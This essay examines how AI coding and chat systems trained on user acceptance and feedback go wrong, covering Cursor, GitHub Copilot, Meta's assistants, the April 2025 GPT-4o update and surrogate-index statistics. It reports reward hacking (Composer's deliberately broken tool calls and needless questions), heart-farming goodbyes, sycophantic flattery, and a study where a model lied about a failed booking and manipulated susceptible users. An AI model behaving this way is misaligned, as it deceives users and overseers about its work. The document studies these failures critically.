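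An acceptance rate can be too high, according to Cognition's *Windsurf Tab v2*, which describes an update to a code editor. A tool that made suggestions only when it was nearly certain would offer only obvious ones, about once an hour. Cognition instead kept the frequency of predictions constant and tried to increase the total amount of code that users accepted. In testing, some users called a model too aggressive and others called the same model not bold enough, so Cognition let each user choose how aggressive the suggestions should be.

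### Counting the code that stays

Acceptance rates also don't measure how much code a suggestion adds. Suppose programmers accept a 10-character suggestion half the time and a 100-character one 30% of the time. The short suggestion has the higher acceptance rate, but it adds an average of only five characters each time it is shown, while the long one adds 30.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes this problem in Copilot. GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It added other measures, including accepted and retained characters, which count only text that stays in the programmer's code. They exclude suggestions that people accept and soon delete, as the students in the Clover study did with about half of theirs. A later Copilot model raised accepted and retained characters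 by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

An early version of GitHub's model, trained with reinforcement learning, produced completions that were too long and padded with comments, which are notes for human readers that don't affect how a program runs. GitHub then penalised unnecessary comments. The reward scored quality, relevance and helpfulness, so the new character count may not have caused the padding. But a character count would reward the same behaviour whenever programmers left the comments in place. It would also score a 30-line solution above an equally good three-line one.

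### Composer's two reward hacks

Cursor also makes Composer, an agent that reads files, edits them and runs commands to carry out a whole request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions, which can reproduce a user's computer fairly well but not the user's behavior. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described a further stage that trains Composer on users' responses and produces a new version as often as every five hours.

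In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, this training raised the persistence of the agent's edits in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. But these measures are stricter than counting keypresses. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz explain that Cursor checks what fraction of an agent's changes remain after fixed intervals. It also uses a language model to read the user's next message. A request for the next feature suggests that the work was good, while a pasted error report suggests a problem.

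Composer still learned ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. It acts through tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, an attempt at a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, while a broken call receives no score. Each failure makes ordinary attempts at such tasks less likely without making broken calls less likely, so the share of broken calls can grow. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

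Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid the penalty for a bad edit by asking a question instead. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but this reward never made asking worse than editing. The rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

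Cursor had left broken calls out of the data, so they were not penalized, and neither were unnecessary questions, because the reward for inaction was zero. Tab's reward for inaction is also zero, but showing a suggestion has a positive expected reward whenever its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A developer who thinks a tool acts too rarely can penalize inaction. With a penalty of *c* for showing nothing, Tab's threshold would fall to 0.25 − *c*, so a penalty of 0.1 would give showing the 15% suggestions in the example the same expected reward as showing nothing.

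The billing company would face the same problem if its system could leave a difficult charge blank for the clerk to fill in. Blank charges would not count as overrides, so the override rate would fall as the clerk did more of the work.

### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with in real use. In a simulation, a model that hacks its reward gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack becomes in effect a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward must mean a better model.

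That last condition is most of what needs to be proved. The reward for clarifying questions did not capture what users wanted, and Cursor noticed when a separate metric, the editing rate, fell. Staff can watch for such signs in a simulation too. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that during simulated training the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal among its tools. The team monitored for such behaviour and added rewards to correct it.

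Users can object only to faults they notice. An agent that keeps asking needless questions annoys people at once, but a missing permission check may cause no trouble until somebody exploits it. The user sees a working feature and moves on to the next one, and Cursor treats moving on as a strong sign of success. Training would then reinforce whatever produced the fault.

Composer usually receives its feedback within an hour, but many problems take far longer to appear. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for bug fixes in the 30 days after projects adopted agents' code. Half of the fixes came within the first week, but at its fastest pace Composer goes through more than 30 versions in a week. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed lines of code for at least five months. Among lines that somebody eventually changed, the median time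 to the first change was about 40 days, or about 190 versions at the same pace. Many of those changes were improvements rather than repairs, but a persistence check after an hour would have missed nearly all of them.

### What happens to accepted code later

Several studies follow pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Merging is a form of acceptance, usually more considered than pressing Tab to accept a suggestion, but it can still be cursory. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

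Three of the studies used AIDev, a public dataset that covers five coding agents from December 2024 to July 2025. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports how often projects merged each agent's work. Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) counted reverts, which undo a change, over the following 90 days. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted later pull requests that fixed a fault in the merged one, using human reviewers and a language model to confirm the link.

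| Agent | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Fixed within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 14.5% | 3.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 12.5% | 3.5% |

Agents with higher merge rates tended to have fewer reverts, which supports acceptance as a guide to quality. But their code also tended to need more fixes, and Codex had both the highest merge rate and the highest fix rate. Five agents are too few to establish either pattern. The fix rates for Cursor and Claude Code are based on only eight and two pull requests, respectively, and the studies of reverts and fixes used different methods to select projects.

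The merge rates are also hard to compare. Codex users normally review its work before opening a pull request, as Rahman and colleagues explain, so some failed attempts never enter the count. This raises Codex's merge rate, just as hiding weak suggestions raises Tab's acceptance rate. The revert figures may include reverts of somebody else's work, because Kraishan identified reverts from the messages on later changes to the file that each pull request had altered most.

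Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared the agents' merged pull requests that later needed a fix with those that did not, which helps show whether reviewers could have foreseen the problems. Of the signals available at the time of the merge, only the number of commits, or saved steps, differed much between the two groups. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran an automatic code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. They too concluded that a successful merge was not a reliable sign of quality, because some of the fixes had introduced new and often severe bugs.

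In the same projects and period, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests needed a confirmed fix within 30 days, compared with 2.3% of people's. After adjusting for differences between projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Part of such a gap can come from how busy people are. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company that had told its engineers to double their output. Within a week of merging AI-labelled work, engineers opened a bug fix in the same codebase 5.3 percentage points more often than after other work. But they also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, and the two increases did not differ significantly. The researchers could not link a fix to the code it repaired, so the result is only suggestive. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed each link,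 so extra activity is a weaker explanation for their gap.

The most detailed evidence on persistence comes from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), which tracked lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. At the end, 75.8% of agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6% of people's. But agents' lines were newer on average, and after adjustments, the rates at which agents' and people's lines were changed did not differ significantly. However, agents' lines received corrective changes at a 49% higher rate (95% confidence interval 5% to 112%). By 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Agents' code also introduced severe security warnings about 1.5 times as often per line.

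Code retention is therefore a limited measure of correctness, because most lines that people change have nothing wrong with them and most faulty lines stay in place until somebody finds the fault. On these data, a company that rewarded retention alone could judge the agents at least as good as people, but it would judge them worse if it counted bug fixes.

The extra bug fixes are less certain than the similar survival rates. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), Rahman, Begoug and Shihab repeated five published designs on their own data and could change each result by altering one choice of method. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant overall difference in survival within projects. Whether agents' code needed more correction depended on how they classified the purpose of each change. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (kappa 0.38), while language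 models agreed with them about as well as a second person did (0.69 to 0.72). Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases. Their labels closely matched one author's on a sample of 100 changes (kappa 0.94), so their finding of extra bug fixes may well hold for their own data.

Some problems appear only across a whole project. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) starts from an earlier finding that maintainers merged 83.8% of a sample of Claude Code's pull requests, and examines whether such acceptance leads to lasting benefits. The study compared projects before and after they adopted Cursor. According to Xia and Miller's summary of the results for 807 projects, development sped up temporarily, but the code became persistently more complex and triggered more automatic warnings, which eventually slowed the work down. A user judging one edit at a time would have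 little reason to reject any of the edits that together caused these problems.

None of these studies compares a model trained on acceptance with one trained some other way, so they cannot show that such training caused the later problems. Much of the code also came from agents of early 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. The studies can still show when acceptance is more informative. In Xia and Miller's data, for each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review, changes to agents' code came about 6% faster relative to people's code. Projects that skip reviews may differ in other ways, but a developer who trains on merges could at least record whether anyone had read the code first.

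## Chat assistants trained on users' reactions

Programmers respond to nearly every suggestion from a coding tool, even if they only ignore it and keep typing. Most people who use a chat assistant read the answer and move on, so the assistant's developer has to learn from the few who press a feedback button. Users may also be unable to check the answer, whereas a programmer can at least run the code. Meta and OpenAI have published unusually frank accounts of training on these reactions.

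### Meta's model of a heart reaction

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart emojis. Users can attach a heart to any message from the Meta AI assistant, but they do so for only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers chose the heart over thumbs-up and thumbs-down because its meaning was clear, Meta's traffic still supplied enough hearts, and people who gave more of them were more likely to keep using the assistant.

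A new user counted as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. Among users who were similarly active on the first day, a share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 1.08 times the odds of retention. That would correspond to a retention rate of 31.6% instead of 30%. The odds ratio was 1.05 for thumbs-up and 0.93 for thumbs-down.

The researchers built a reward model that estimates the probability of a heart from up to ten turns of the conversation and the assistant's latest response. They trained it on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because hearts are rare in ordinary traffic. At the natural rate, collecting those 100,000 hearts would take about 100 million messages. They counted every message without a heart as a negative example, although many of the people who read them were presumably satisfied.

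The reward model scores a message that received a heart higher than one that didn't about 85% of the time. The researchers also ran ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the reward model's scores for each version. Those averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in Meta's A/B tests. Ten versions is a small sample, but even the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is about 0.80. Meta could therefore use the model to reject versions likely to earn fewer hearts before any user saw them.

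However, the correlation concerns hearts, and Han and colleagues warn that retention is much harder to predict. The ten versions had also not been trained to earn hearts, so they could not have learned to exploit the reward model's faults. One fault was that it could barely distinguish factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

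### What the heart reward changed

The researchers then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both measured by reward models trained on annotators' judgements. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
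|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose 28%, from about 1,000 per million messages to 1,280. The smaller rise is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 18.7%, and the true uncertainty is probably greater because the calculation treats prompts as independent, even though one person may send many.

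Han and colleagues describe the losses in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because the score has no natural zero, and adding ten to every score would leave the reward model's preferences unchanged. The gap between two scores is more informative. The reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, in which a gap of *g* means that annotators would prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability

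1 / (1 + exp(−*g*))

The largest loss, 0.25, therefore corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, and the smaller loss, 0.07, to about 52%. The versions trained for hearts were less helpful, but by less than "−16%" suggests.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest heart weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who were still typing.

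This reward hack explains little of the 28% gain. If goodbyes still earned hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% of responses would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from the warmer tone. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship.

Han and colleagues do not report how the new versions affected retention, even though its correlation with hearts was one of their reasons for choosing hearts. That correlation compares different users, so it may only mean that people who already like the assistant both give hearts and come back. The random assignment could have shown whether the new versions brought people back. They may instead have made people less likely to return, because a needless goodbye can earn a heart and end a conversation that the user wanted to continue.

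Even if hearts caused retention, the regression would predict almost no benefit. The odds ratio of 1.08 is for a ten-point increase in the share of hearts, and the best version raised that share by 0.028 points. If the researchers measured the share per message, the odds of retention would rise by about 0.02%. At a retention rate of 30%, an A/B test would need about two billion users per version to have a 90% chance of detecting this effect. The warmer tone may have raised or lowered retention by more than this, but we can't tell which from hearts alone.

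### Characters trained for engagement

Another Meta team did measure users' behavior after a change, though only for a week. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team wanted to raise engagement breadth and engagement depth. Breadth is the average share of the periods in a test during which a user engaged, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged.

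Trained annotators compared pairs of responses and chose the more engaging one, and a reward model trained on their choices provided the main reward. Of the eight versions released to the public, the best for breadth raised it by 8.8%, and another raised depth by at least 18.2% (the report gives more than one figure for depth).

Version 12 was the main failure. On prompts from users' conversations, the reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful releases. On prompts from internal testers, it scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. When Meta tried version 12 on users, depth fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed version 12 towards responses that the reward model could not score reliably. The reward that failed came mainly from paid annotators, so a company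 can't avoid over-optimisation just by ignoring users' ratings.

The team responded by limiting the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the reward model prefers the new version to the old one. It should stay below 65%, and ideally be about 60%. The team also treats a large gap between the win rates on users' and testers' prompts as a warning. In effect, the limit restricts how much a version can change before Meta tests it on people. This fits the over-optimisation curve that Gao and colleagues found.

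Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement improved again. But the team had also changed its training data and annotation guidelines because version 12 used too many emojis, so the limit may not be the only reason for the improvement. One failure among eight releases is also little evidence for setting the limit at exactly 65%.

Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict users' reactions. Predictions of a thumbs-up agreed well with the annotators' reward model when ranking versions, but the team judged them unsuitable as a direct reward for four reasons:

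- Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. They wait for the final answer, so the prediction favours a long answer over a useful question.
- Many thumbs-up come at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. The prediction then rewards flattery.
- Some uses attract a larger share of positive ratings than others. A model can predict ratings partly by recognising, for example, that a conversation is romantic role-play and not a request for an image.
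- A user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the rating, so the prediction can depend on earlier messages more than on the response it is supposed to judge.

Cursor's Composer asked too many clarifying questions because its reward didn't penalize them, while a model trained for thumbs-up may ask too few. Neither reward balanced the drawbacks of asking against those of guessing.

The team still found a use for users' reactions. It generates several answers to a prompt, ranks them and trains the chat model on the best. The ranking is based partly on predictions of whether the user will give a thumbs-up and whether they will continue the conversation within ten minutes. This gives the predictions some influence without making them the target of reinforcement learning.

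Changing the reward to correct a behaviour doesn't always work. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer earn reward. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

Specialising in conversation also made the model worse at mathematics and programming. By version 7, it scored 50.5% on MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the general model of the same size. On a test of basic programming, it scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0%. Those losses may matter little in a product meant for entertainment, and the characters got better at following their instructions, with violations falling from 26.6% of responses in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. But a seven-day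 test cannot show whether people who talked more to the characters were glad of it months later.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a more serious version of the flattery problem when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively, encouraged impulsive decisions and reinforced their anger and doubts. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

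OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

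A simple example shows how changes can look safe separately and fail together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while a reward based on ratings scores the flattering one 0.6 points higher. If ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the flattering answer wins when

0.6*w* > 0.2(1 − *w*)

which means when *w* exceeds 25%. Two changes that each gave ratings a 15% share would pass if the company tested them separately, but together they would favour flattery.

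Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, users liked the update. According to four employees cited in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), users also became more likely to return each day. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone discussed its sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the favourable results from users, and later said this decision was wrong.

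OpenAI finished the release on Friday, 25 April. Complaints arrived immediately, and by Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had acknowledged that the last couple of updates had the problem, but the company wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

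The rise in daily returns matters for any company hoping to correct a fast signal with a slower one. At Meta, nobody reported whether hearts brought people back. At OpenAI, ratings and return visits both improved, which supported releasing a version that the company withdrew within days. Giving more weight to return visits would have made the mistaken decision look more justified.

People may return to an assistant because it is useful or because they depend on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and MIT in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, so more frequent use is poor evidence of benefit. The finding doesn't prove that heavy use was harmful, since people who were already struggling may have turned to ChatGPT more often.

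The same article identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. The cases involve ChatGPT generally, not just the April update, which was in use for only a few days, so they don't establish that training on ratings caused the crises. But they do show that severe harm can go unnoticed in an average. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version changed all of those users from satisfied to dissatisfied, overall satisfaction would fall by only 0.07 percentage points.

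### What OpenAI did afterwards

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In a fuller account a few days later, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests looked good, and give more weight to testers' judgement.

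OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it doesn't define those measures or give results. It says OpenAI cares less about how long people spend in ChatGPT than about whether they accomplish what they came to do, but still tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

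GPT-5, which OpenAI released the same month, was less agreeable. Many users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The accompanying goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

In December 2025, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. The signals included people's choices between two answers shown side by side. ChatGPT collected millions of these choices a day.

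Schechner and colleagues also explain why OpenAI valued these choices. Prerelease versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on them showed little improvement in science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare two models' answers. The wider shift to training on user feedback also produced a large rise in ChatGPT's daily users. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI said it had since limited the influence of user feedback and balanced it with expert review and safety testing. But by the end of 2025, the company was again trying to make more use of the same kind of signal.

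### Experiments with susceptible users

Months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what might happen if a company trained a chatbot on ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used other language models to simulate users and repeatedly retrained a small safety-trained model on its best- and worst-rated conversations.

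The researchers designed four settings in which bad behaviour could earn good ratings. In one, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Admitting the failure earned poor ratings, so the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In others, it learned to encourage harmful habits or agree with extreme political opinions. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

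They then made only 2% of the users in a therapy-like setting susceptible, meaning that those users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with the other 98%. It could identify the susceptible users from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the result held even when those details did not mention gullibility.

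The majority offered so little protection because a model that can recognise susceptible users can learn to give them harmful answers without losing reward elsewhere. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and give +1 to a harmful answer and −1 to a sound one, while everyone else does the reverse. Always giving sound answers averages 0.96, always giving harmful ones averages −0.96, and giving harmful answers only to susceptible users averages 1. Targeting raises the overall average by only 0.04, but in a conversation with a susceptible user, the harmful answer scores two points more than the sound one, and the model can learn from that difference.

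Targeting also makes the problem harder to detect. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but not always. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about success, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead.

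These experiments show that training on ratings can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, most conversations lasted only one or two turns, and none of the ratings came from real people. They argue that testing this on real users would be costly and could be unethical. Wen and colleagues' study did involve people, but they were judging the accuracy of answers, not seeking personal advice.

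Later research suggests that training for a warmer tone, which Meta's heart reward produced, can make models less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for warmth and estimated that it raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on the original questions and by 11 points when the user also stated a belief. Meta's versions were trained differently and its researchers did not report factual accuracy, so the same losses may not have occurred. But the heart reward would have done little to prevent them, since its model could not reliably distinguish true answers from false ones.

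### Whether ratings are the main cause of sycophancy

Sycophancy can arise without any thumbs-up data. Language models first learn to predict text, then usually train on example answers, and only then on people's preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy across every saved version of models whose developers had published the whole training process, and found that it arose mainly in the first two stages.

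*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that one study found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but a later attempt did not find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. It also cites a study in which 11 models affirmed whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases. That study found that the preference data used in training rewarded this kind of social agreement.

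A model can become sycophantic early in training and grow more so when a developer uses ratings as a reward. OpenAI's experience is more direct evidence about ratings from live users, because the new version was noticeably worse than the previous one. But OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a test that isolates the effect of the ratings. The research on open models makes it less likely that removing ratings would eliminate sycophancy, and it gives developers a reason to check for sycophancy before adding ratings.

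### What users know that annotators miss

Paid annotators are also a proxy for a product's users. Han and colleagues point out that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, while users have their own goals and circumstances. Those guidelines may barely cover what makes a good companion or a comforting reply, yet companionship and comfort are among the areas where users give hearts most often.

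Psychiatrists at Stanford and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, yet many users missed the older model's warmth. Their complaints are evidence of a preference that a safety assessment would not measure, but not that GPT-4o was better for them.

Annotators' judgements can be inconsistent too. Nie and colleagues had three people judge which response in each pair was more engaging. Training a reward model on one randomly chosen judgement per pair raised its agreement with single judgements only from 59.0% to 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the same training raised agreement from 66.8% to 71.0%. These judgements therefore contain a lot of noise, but a reward model can still learn from them.

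A single rating can also be nearly as useful as a comparison. Han and colleagues took a public set of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at choosing the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs. A company could therefore train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without asking users to compare answers.

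Live conversations can expose problems that developers missed. Nie and colleagues found that their characters often replied in English to people writing in Hindi. After the team trained on examples of this failure and corrected the reward model's preference for English, wrong-language replies fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set. Training on prompts from conversations with the latest version, rather than with older versions, also raised engagement depth by 10.6%.

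Users exposed the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update, although their ratings had helped cause it. People who saw one flattering answer in an A/B test could easily approve of it. Once everyone had the new version, users complained publicly that it called them geniuses and praised absurd business ideas. Written complaints are harder to turn into a reward than a thumbs-up, but OpenAI learned from them what was wrong within two days.

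## Predicting long-run outcomes from early signals

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction but has not published how it measures that satisfaction. Any company that wants its decisions to reflect long-run results has to choose a version before those results exist. One solution is a surrogate index, which predicts a long-run outcome from one or more early proxies. Economists developed the method to evaluate policies such as job training, and many technology companies now use it for product tests.

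### Building an index

An index needs two sets of data. Old records contain the early proxies and the eventual outcome. The new experiment contains the proxies and the version each user had, but the outcome isn't known yet. The company uses the old records to fit a model that predicts the outcome from the proxies, applies it to each user in the experiment, and compares the average predictions for the two versions.

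Suppose the billing company has five years of records, covering 1,000 yearly contracts. For each contract it knows the override rate *o* on the client's charges in an early month, the share *c* of the client's billing questions that the client had to raise again within a week, and whether the client renewed. A linear regression gives

predicted renewal rate = 1.00 − 1.0·*o* − 0.5·*c*

The company then runs a one-month experiment with two versions of its system.

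| | Override rate | Repeat contact | Predicted renewal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 10% | 10% | 85% |
| New version | 7% | 12% | 87% |

The drop in overrides adds three points and the rise in repeat contact takes away one, so the index forecasts a gain of two points. Without the index, a manager would see one proxy improve and the other get worse, and would have to guess which mattered more.

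In general, let *Y* be the long-run outcome, *S* the proxies and *X* facts that the experiment cannot change, such as the size of the contract. The index is the average outcome in the old records for users with given values of *S* and *X*:

μ(*s*, *x*) = E[*Y* | *S* = *s*, *X* = *x*, old records]

If *S*(1) and *S*(0) are a user's proxies under the new and old versions, the estimated effect is

E[μ(*S*(1), *X*) − μ(*S*(0), *X*)]

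averaged over the users in the experiment. In a linear model without interactions, this is the experiment's effect on each proxy multiplied by that proxy's coefficient, then added up.

### The assumptions behind it

The theory comes from medical trials. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a surrogate. By this criterion, blood pressure could stand in for strokes in a drug trial only if, among patients with the same blood pressure, knowing who had taken the drug did not help predict who would have a stroke.

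Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, extended this idea to several proxies at once and to cases where the treatment and the long-run outcome appear in separate datasets. The *Review of Economic Studies* printed the final version in 2026, after earlier versions had circulated for years as working papers. Let *W* be the version a user receives and let *G* mark whether a record comes from the old data or the experiment. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". The method rests on three assumptions:

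- Unconfoundedness, or *W* ⊥ (*Y*(0), *Y*(1), *S*(0), *S*(1)) | *X* in the experiment. Among clients with the same *X*, the version a client receives has nothing to do with how that client would respond to either version. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy, or *W* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X* in the experiment. Among similar clients with the same override rate and repeat contact, those on the new version are as likely to renew as those on the old one. This is Prentice's criterion.
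- Comparability, or *G* ⊥ *Y* | *S*, *X*. Clients with the same proxies and characteristics are as likely to renew now as they were in the old records.

Medical researchers had relied on comparability without stating it, according to Athey and colleagues.

Surrogacy is the hardest assumption to defend. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, it requires that the version affect the outcome only through the proxies and that no unmeasured factor influence both the proxies and the outcome. A randomised experiment guarantees neither condition, because the company randomises versions, not override rates.

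An unmeasured factor can make the forecast too optimistic. Suppose clients with complicated contracts have more overrides and are also more likely to leave, for reasons unrelated to billing. The regression would then overstate the effect of overrides on renewals. If cutting overrides by one point raises renewals by only 0.3 points, the new version's three-point cut adds 0.9 points, not the three forecast. After subtracting one point for repeat contact, the true effect is a loss of 0.1 points instead of a gain of two. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a method for cases with hidden factors like this.

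The index also misses any effect on the long-run outcome that does not act through the proxies, such as clients' annoyance at an invoice that merges several fees into one total. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes such effects as common in practice. A company cannot check for them unless it has data on both the version and the long-run outcome for the same users.

Adding proxies can help by covering more of the ways a version affects the outcome. Athey and colleagues give the example of an index that predicts purchases from clicks on informative advertisements. The index would overrate a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Including time spent on the seller's website would reduce the error, since most of those people would soon leave.

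### When a new screen changes how clerks review

An index based on overrides is especially fragile because the override rate depends on the clerk as well as the system. Suppose the billing company keeps the same AI system, which still gets 10% of charges wrong, but gives clerks a new screen with "accept" already selected. On the old screen, clerks overrode 80% of the wrong charges and 2% of the correct ones, for an override rate of 9.8%. On the new screen, they pay less attention and override 50% of the wrong charges and 1% of the correct ones, so the rate falls to 5.9%.

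The index would forecast a 3.9-point rise in renewals. But renewals will probably fall, because missed errors have risen from 2% of charges (12 a year per client) to 5% (30 a year per client). Comparability no longer holds, because a 5.9% override rate used to indicate fewer mistakes and now indicates less careful checking. If the company tests the two screens against each other, surrogacy fails too, because the new screen harms clients through errors that the override rate does not count.

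The index could also lead a company to reject a good screen. If a screen that displays the relevant contract clause raised error detection to 95%, and clerks still overrode 2% of correct charges, the override rate would rise to 11.3%. The index would then forecast a 1.5-point fall in renewals, even though missed errors had dropped to three a year per client.

Including repeat contact gives some protection against a misleading forecast, since clients who receive wrong charges may have to ask about them more than once. But if the careless screen raised repeat contact from 10% to 14%, the forecast would fall by only two points, leaving a predicted gain of 1.9 points. A better addition would be the share of accepted charges that an audit finds wrong, which would rise from 2.2% to 5.3%. The company would need past audits to learn how that share relates to renewals.

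### A check against nine years of data

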